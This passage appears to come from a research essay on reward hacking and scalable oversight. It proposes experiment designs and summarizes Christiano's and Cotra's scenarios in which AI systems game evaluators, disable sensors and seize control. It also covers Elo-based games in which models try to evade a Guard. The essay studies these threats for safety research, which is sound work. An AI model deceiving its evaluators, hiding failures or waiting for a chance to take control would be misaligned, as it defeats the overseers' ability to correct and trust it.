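Each pairing of supervisor and policy has three runs, and so 600 checked answers at each checkpoint. Because the answers to the questions are known, researchers can choose the samples so that a third of the answers in every pairing are wrong. This gives 200 wrong answers per pairing and prevents people from becoming more trusting just because a stronger policy is usually right. For rates near 50%, the smallest difference that a standard test would detect with 80% probability is about

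2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.14,

or 14 percentage points.

This calculation assumes the answers are independent, but answers from the same run share whatever tricks the model learned in that run. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, for example, only three of the five Gemma runs showed hacking. If the true rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest detectable difference between two pairings grows to about 27 points. Checking more answers would hardly reduce this, and detecting a difference of 14 points would take eight runs per pairing even with unlimited checking.

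The crossed design recovers much of this loss because researchers can average over all four policies when comparing one-minute with thirty-minute supervisors. This gives 12 runs on each side and a detectable difference of about 13 points. Interactions are harder to detect. Testing whether the extra time helps more with the two smaller policies than with the two larger ones leaves only six runs in each of four groups, and the two effects would have to differ by about 27 points to be detected. The experiment could therefore detect a substantial benefit from more time but might well miss an interaction that makes the benefit disappear. If money is short, researchers should check fewer answers in each run and pay for more runs.

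### Results that could mislead

A task that is too easy leaves little to measure, so Kenton and colleagues chose problems that left the policy room to improve at both solving and criticizing. If a policy is right 90% of the time and there is no answer key, people have to check 2,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones, which takes 333 hours at 10 minutes each. A task can also be too hard, like the one on which Wang's smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with correct rewards.

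Acceptance rates near 0% or 100% cause a similar problem. A rise from 98% to 99% changes the logit by as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, but with 200 wrong answers it means accepting only two more, so a few chance verdicts could determine the exponent. Researchers should use a pilot to choose time limits under which most supervisors accept between about 20% and 80% of wrong answers, though training may still push the weakest group close to 100%.

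Errors in the gold standard can make capable policies appear to hack more than they do. Suppose the gold standard wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, and the supervisor accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of truly wrong ones. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, the measured false positive rate is 21%, close to the true 20%. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, it is 33%, because more than a fifth of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. Something similar happened in Wang's data, where 12 of the 17 errors found in the gold standard came from the pairing of the more capable policy with the strongest judge. Whoever runs the experiment should therefore recheck, for every pairing, a sample of the answers that the supervisor accepted but the gold standard marked wrong.

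Using one family of models removes many differences between policies, but the result may hold only for that family. Repeating the experiment with the smallest and largest policies in a second family would add 18 runs, or 24 with the gold-reward runs, and would at least show whether the effect has the same direction.

AI judges could replace the people at a fraction of the price. The weakened judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was something like a rushed supervisor. A full set of runs with AI judges would be a good pilot, because it would reveal faults in the procedure before anyone pays for 8,800 hours of work. But Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. If people judge some of the same answers, researchers can check whether giving the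 AI judge more reasoning catches the same mistakes as giving people more time. Without this check, the AI judge's exponent is weak evidence about the human one.

### When no hacking appears

The policies may also fail to hack at all. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI describes building about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, including hints that made each exploit possible to work out. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the instructions told them to look for hacks, and the group considered such instructions too unrealistic. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

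EleutherAI then trained models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, the OpenAI model used exploits in about 25% of cases and the Qwen model in under 5%. The two models had about the same ability to hack but very different tendencies to do it. Researchers who tested only Qwen models could mistake their low tendency to hack for the effect of good supervision.

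A run may also be too short for a rare trick to spread. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tricks took over after the judge had rewarded them between 234 and 804 times. Suppose a policy produces a trick once in 10,000 answers and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. In a run of 76,800 answers, the length used in that study, the trick would earn only about six rewards at its starting frequency. Researchers can do this calculation before training to avoid a run that is probably too short, but only for tricks they already know about.

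To interpret a null result, researchers need at least one run in which hacking should be easy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* included a judge that accepted any answer not written in the required box, and the policy was exploiting it by step 150. A run like this shows that the training recipe can produce hacking and that the measurements can detect it. If hacking does not appear under the human groups, that result is then informative, at least for policies of that size and runs of that length. Planting tricks in the policy beforehand would produce more hacking, but it would also fix how often each policy uses them at the start, and differences in that starting rate may be one of the main ways capability affects hacking.

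### Forecasting the onset

SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, could help plan the runs. It forecasts when at least half of a policy's answers will be hacks, without training that policy. For each programming problem, it stores the probability that the policy's answer is correct, a hack or something else. Researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the policy many times before training. At every simulated step, SimHack draws answers from these probabilities and updates them according to which answers received more reward than the others. A rewarded hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on other problems. SimHack estimates the size of these effects from records of real training runs.

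Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters and then forecast eight training recipes for a policy with 4 billion. Its forecasts of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the typical onset of five more gave an average error of 23.5%. The forecasts also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the real runs. One of the eight recipes contributed no error to either average, probably because its runs never reached the 50% mark and so all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would still be clearly lower, at 12.9% against 26.9%.

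The ten small runs took about 133 chip-hours, less than three average runs of the larger policy. SimHack could therefore soon save more compute than it uses by showing which runs need to be longer for hacking to appear. It may also be more reliable than a forecast from the starting policy alone, since Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the 50% mark. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used starting frequencies to predict which of several tricks would prevail within a run, not which of several policies would hack first, so the two findings don't conflict.

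SimHack has so far forecast only two planted loopholes in programming tasks, both of which a program could detect. The target runs drew on the same problems as the reference runs, and Deng and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the supervisor. SimHack's forecasts also can't replace the runs with large policies, because they assume that a large policy responds to rewards as a small one does, apart from its different starting habits. The experiment is meant to test this assumption.

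## From measured curves to scenarios in which oversight is gamed

A curve fitted to the results of the proposed experiment would let developers estimate how much supervision their next model needs. Some researchers worry that supervision could eventually fail altogether, even if people keep improving it. Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate, and Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, have described how this might happen. Their scenarios are arguments rather than measurements in Steinhardt's sense, but they depend on claims that measurements could support or weaken.

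### Better measures that still fail

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing easily measured goals from those that are hard to measure. Persuading people is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. Machine learning favors easily measured goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever raises the measure. Police who optimize for fewer complaints may eventually do best by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures.

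For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems grow more complex, finding the faults becomes too hard for people, so they hand that job to machine learning too, which needs its own easy measure. Christiano expects there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

The second half of the post considers AI systems that seek influence. Whatever its ultimate goal, such a system has a reason to perform well in training, because good performance earns it more responsibility. Christiano argued that people can suppress these systems only while people or their tools understand more than the systems do. He didn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

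*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) focuses on the measurement problem and describes people responding to it competently. The early failures are easy to understand and have sensible remedies. When an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, trainers apply a large penalty for frauds that come to light later. When a factory colludes with its auditors to inflate its quarterly results, they use the corrected figures after an audit. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine, so trainers check on the city by satellite. They later audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on a hundred others.

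The remedies train the AI systems to avoid anything that would ever cause a report of trouble. Meanwhile, machines design and build more and more of the factories, sensors and defenses. Eventually, people have to ask another AI to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, and auditors trained to be more skeptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand. In the end, the systems disable the sensors and fill the records with good news, and people lose control without any report of trouble.

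Christiano meant this story as a pessimistic case. Compared with what Christiano expected, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The story takes about three years, and Christiano thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

### A model that does whatever scores well

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of task until Alex can do scientific research on its own. Cotra explores what would follow from three assumptions, without claiming that all of them are true: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and developers take only basic safety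 measures.

Alex comes to understand machine learning and the psychology of its evaluators. It usually gets the most reward by doing good work, but where the evaluators are mistaken, it gets more by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. In Cotra's example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would get more reward by not saying that the Earth goes around the Sun. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean doing whatever scores best, including deceiving evaluators when that leads to a higher score.

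Better feedback might not remove the incentive. Suppose evaluators reward honest work in 995 of 1,000 situations, and reward only a deceptive answer in the other five. An honest model earns 995 rewards and a model that plays the training game earns 1,000. If Magma hires more careful evaluators who make only one such mistake, the difference shrinks to one reward, but the honest model still earns less. Cotra accepts that better feedback would improve Alex's behavior in nearly all everyday situations. But honesty would at best tie with playing the training game, and only if better feedback eliminated every mistake that Alex could recognize.

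Punishing bad behavior has a similar limitation. Suppose Alex can earn 90 points by continuing to behave well, or 100 by seizing control of its own rewards, but loses 100 if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying has the higher expected reward when

100p − 100(1 − p) > 90, or p > 95%.

If the penalty rises to 1,000 points, Alex needs about a 99% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Researchers would then see fewer failed attempts, and any remaining attempt would be very likely to succeed. Cotra therefore expects punishing warning signs to select for patience. The example assumes that Alex can judge its chances accurately. The larger penalty would still prevent a takeover if those chances never reached 99%.

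### Four premises and how to test them

The scenarios differ in important ways. For instance, Christiano's 2021 story doesn't require a model with a hidden goal, while Cotra's requires a model that understands its own training. But they share four premises, and strong evidence against any one of them would make the scenarios much less likely.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
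| Supervisors keep making errors that a policy can exploit | After training, false positive rates stay high however much skill or effort supervisors add | The rates fall to near zero, even on tasks at the limit of the supervisor's ability |
| Capable models find these errors | Larger policies hack more at the same accuracy and optimization pressure | Larger policies hack no more, even when honest work earns little |
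| Patches select for subtler exploits | After each patch, a stronger checker catches a smaller share of the remaining hacks | Hacks that the patch didn't target also disappear |
| Nobody notices the failure in time | Detection rates for known hacks fall as models improve | Detection keeps up with the models |

**Exploitable errors** have been common in experiments. Even the best judge in Wang's main experiment came to accept about half of the wrong answers. But judges that first committed to their own answers accepted almost none, as long as they could solve the problems. The premise is therefore most plausible for tasks that nobody can do or check reliably, and those tasks also lack a gold standard.

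Developers may also be unaware of many of the errors in their own rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training on software repairs, where the model could pass the tests by finding a published fix instead of working one out. The developers cut off the model's access to outside networks to prevent this. An agent that searched for exploits still found many that the developers had not seen during training and their cleanup did not cover.

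It is less clear **whether capable models find the errors**, because the controlled experiments on model size conflict. *SpecBench* found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Both weaker and stronger models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests because their programs came closer to what the task required.

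That benefit could disappear when honest work becomes too difficult. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that solved problems honestly for part of training, then returned to hacking. It limited how many correct answers could count toward each training update. As the limit fell from 50 to 10, both of the small models tested returned to hacking sooner. With easier problems and no limit, one of them never returned to hacking.

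**Patches that select for subtler exploits** appear in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100, scores peaked early, but the models kept finding loopholes. Later outputs often used the same exploit in a less obvious form, because many patches had banned a visible feature of it without fixing the fault in the reward. Christiano describes the same pattern, but the researchers blame superficial patches and say that repairing the reward itself would be different.

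Khalifa and colleagues had more success by simply penalizing every hack they detected. In their arithmetic puzzles, true performance recovered and kept improving. The benefit carried over to programming benchmarks, where increasing the penalty reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. These results count against the premise, but a program can check for certain whether a puzzle answer is right, so subtler hacks would still have been penalized, whereas the scenarios concern tasks without such a check.

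A theoretical result also supports patching. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* analyzes a process in which developers repeatedly correct a reward using preferences between behaviors and then retrain the policy. Under certain assumptions, once a correction no longer changes the best policy for the reward, that policy is at least as good as a trusted reference policy. One assumption is that the corrected reward agrees with every preference collected. This does not help if the policy has fooled the people who gave those preferences. In Christiano's story, the process also never stabilizes, because the world keeps changing.

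**Whether anyone notices in time** depends partly on how often careful checkers catch what hurried ones approve, which the proposed experiment would measure. If the catch rate falls steadily as policies improve, developers have a warning. If it stays high, this premise is weaker, at least for the range of models tested. But Christiano points out that fixing small failures promptly could leave no medium-sized failure to alarm people before a large one. In August 2026, after helping investigate the attack on Hugging Face, Cotra wrote in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that such a clear warning might not come again in time, because future agents could hide their tracks better.

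Evidence can also be ambiguous, because a model that passes its tests may be honest or it may only have learned what evaluators want. Cotra expects optimists and pessimists to cite the same results for years. Even a perfect measurement of hacking would not show how quickly companies and governments act on a warning, which matters as much as whether they receive one.

### What the shape of the curve implies

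Much depends on whether supervision has to grow more slowly or more quickly than capability, meaning whether the exponent b/g in the illustrative formula is below or above 1. Suppose each generation of models is ten times as capable as the last and costs ten times as much to train, and supervision initially costs 1% as much as training. If the exponent is 0.5, the cost of supervision rises by a factor of 3.2 per generation, so after four generations it is 0.01% of the cost of training. If the exponent is 1.5, it rises by a factor of 32 per generation and equals the cost of training after four generations.

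A **slowly rising curve** would be good news for developers and would count against the first premise, but only where more supervision of the same kind still helps. If the exponent is 0.5, a model 10,000 times as capable needs 50 hours of supervision per answer instead of 30 minutes. A person could spend 50 hours checking an answer about a long story, but extra time won't help someone who can't understand a factory's design at all. In Christiano's story, people lose the ability to understand what they are overseeing before they run out of money.

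A **steeply rising curve** would support the scenarios, since supervisors would eventually fall behind. But developers would have warning, because they would see the cost of supervision rise with each model. They could respond by training for less time, choosing tasks that are easier to check, or delaying the next model, though competitive pressure might discourage them from doing so.

A **sudden threshold** is more dangerous because it may give no warning. Suppose four policies of increasing size have hacking rates of 12%, 11%, 10% and 9%. A smooth curve through these points predicts about 8% for the next size, but the data are equally consistent with a jump to 70%. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes of this kind in their simulations. A model's ability to reason about loopholes, which Beigi and colleagues hoped would give a warning before hacking appears, rose together with hacking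 as model size increased, so testing successive sizes would have given little notice.

In Cotra's scenario, measured rates of reward hacking would be low and even falling before the model tries to take control. A model that plays the training game gets better at satisfying evaluators as it becomes more capable, and it tries to take control only when it expects to succeed. The attempt would come when the model had an opportunity, not at a particular model size, and a laboratory can't safely provide a real opportunity. Researchers can stage a fake one, but a capable model might wait for evidence that is too hard to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number, an example Cotra cites from Christiano.

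Low hacking rates at every size tested are therefore evidence against a gradual loss of control, but they give little evidence about whether a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave. This makes Cotra's scenario hard to test, which is both a weakness of the argument and a reason for caution. If both low and high rates fit the scenario, hacking curves can't be the main evidence for it.

### Oversight as a contest between Elo ratings

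Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate the chance of successful oversight directly. They had language models play games in which one side, called Houdini, tries to evade oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. From the results between all pairs of models, they calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the Guard's chance of winning is

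p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)),

where E_H and E_G are the ratings of Houdini and the Guard. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 100 points behind wins 36% of games, one that is 200 behind wins 24%, and one that is 400 behind wins 9%. Every 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten, so at 800 points behind, the Guard wins about once for every hundred losses.

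These ratings measure skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when further capability no longer helps. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who never make a mistake always draw, however intelligent they are.

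The slopes of the straight parts are the useful quantities for Steinhardt's question. Let m_G and m_H be the number of points of game skill that one extra point of general capability adds for the Guard and for Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning stays the same if

rise in Houdini's capability / rise in the Guard's capability = m_G / m_H.

This ratio is the return to better supervision, measured in Elo points. If m_G is 1 and m_H is 0.5, a 100-point gain for Guard offsets a 200-point gain for Houdini. If the slopes are equal, only the difference in capability matters, as in the gap account. If m_H is zero, a more capable Houdini is no harder to oversee, which fits the judge account.

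Engels and colleagues also analyzed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose both slopes are 1, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard.

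| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

More steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. Four steps are best in this example, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If Houdini had the advantage at equal capability, a single step would generally be best.

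Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard and the chain has the best number of steps. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a war game about an AI trying to escape. The chances were lower for larger capability gaps. The debate result is not very impressive, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

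The risk accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control falls below half after seven rounds. With a 1% chance per round, this takes 69 rounds.

These figures aren't forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to evade oversight, so the results give the chance of catching a model that is trying to escape, not the chance that it will try. They calculated the figures for chains from single-step games and treated the steps as independent, but a compromised overseer could weaken every later step, or a failure at one step could put people on guard. None of the models learned from playing, whereas a policy in training adapts to its supervisor. Wang's more capable policy mostly didn't fool its judges faster, so slopes from games of deliberate deception may not apply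 to ordinary reward hacking.

### Objections to the scenarios

Supervisors will have help, and their helpers will improve along with the policies. Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence that criticism can help a supervisor even with a task it can't reliably do itself. One of their judges solved only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles alone, but it judged answers to those puzzles much more accurately with a critic's help. However, the critic in that experiment wasn't rewarded for winning, and trained critics have learned to exploit weak judges.

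Christiano's story already includes AI helpers, and they fail because people can't tell true warnings from false ones. Cotra considers training copies of a model to expose one another's lies, and thinks this is possible but needs great caution. To answer these scenarios, researchers would need to show that people can still recognize a critic's true objections after the critic has been trained against human judges, and that people don't get worse at this as the critic improves.

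Developers also have commercial reasons to fix exploits, and the falling cheating rates of released models suggest that these fixes can work. Christiano and Cotra both expect them to work on problems that people can see. Cotra predicts that basic safety measures would eliminate most everyday misbehavior, and worries that this would encourage companies to deploy models that are still dangerous. The commercial incentive is much weaker for harms that customers don't notice or that fall on other people. If the proposed test with two evaluators showed that penalizing visible hacks also reduces subtler ones, ordinary product fixes would offer more protection than they do in the scenarios.

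A trained disposition not to exploit errors may matter more than the strength of the supervisor. People often pass up chances to cheat, and models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how often they hack. Beigi and colleagues found that safety behavior could partly suppress hacking in models that could explain the exploits. If developers instill such a disposition early, a policy may rarely try an exploit, which gives training few chances to reinforce it. Christiano raised a similar possibility in 2019. He suggested that gradual training might produce a policy that roughly does the right thing before it becomes sophisticated enough to seek influence.

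Cotra replies that honesty loses reward wherever the supervisor is wrong, so further training keeps pushing the model away from honesty. She adds that it would be risky to rely on training being too weak to find the higher-reward strategy. This is plausible for a model that can already identify errors to exploit, but how quickly training erodes honesty is an empirical question. Researchers could test this by training several models against the same flawed supervisor, with the models equal in ability but different in their initial tendency to exploit errors. If the honest models stayed honest for much longer than a normal training run, improving a model's initial disposition would deserve at least as much effort as improving supervision.

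### What an approval gap can't show about aims

In the worked example with polished answers, the gap between approval and accuracy grew to 50 points. Such a gap shows that the policy is being rewarded for answers the supervisor wrongly approves, but not that it is trying to deceive anyone. The policy may have picked up a habit of writing polished answers, or it may make the same mistakes as the supervisor. It may also recognize that an answer is wrong and submit it because the supervisor will approve it. These cases need different remedies, because better information might correct a mistake but would not stop a deliberate exploit.

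A small gap is equally ambiguous. In Cotra's scenario, a model that wants to help people and a model with an unrelated goal could behave identically in training, as long as both understand that high scores serve their purposes. In Christiano's 2021 story, a model trained to look good might end up wanting things to look good to human judges, wanting good data to reach copies of itself in training, or having some other goal that it hides until it has enough power. All of these could produce the same approval rate, but they would lead to different failures. A model that cares about appearances would have to corrupt the sensors, while one with another goal would only have to stop people from taking back control.

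*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models tended to earn a high visible reward while doing poorly on the hidden objective. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a more capable model might understand the task and behave worse.

To learn about a model's aims, researchers have to change something that would affect its behavior under one aim but not another. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what a model believed its supervisor would reward. The proposed experiment could apply the same method to policies with equal approval gaps. If one policy changed its answers to suit the new beliefs and the other didn't, the first would be more likely to behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.
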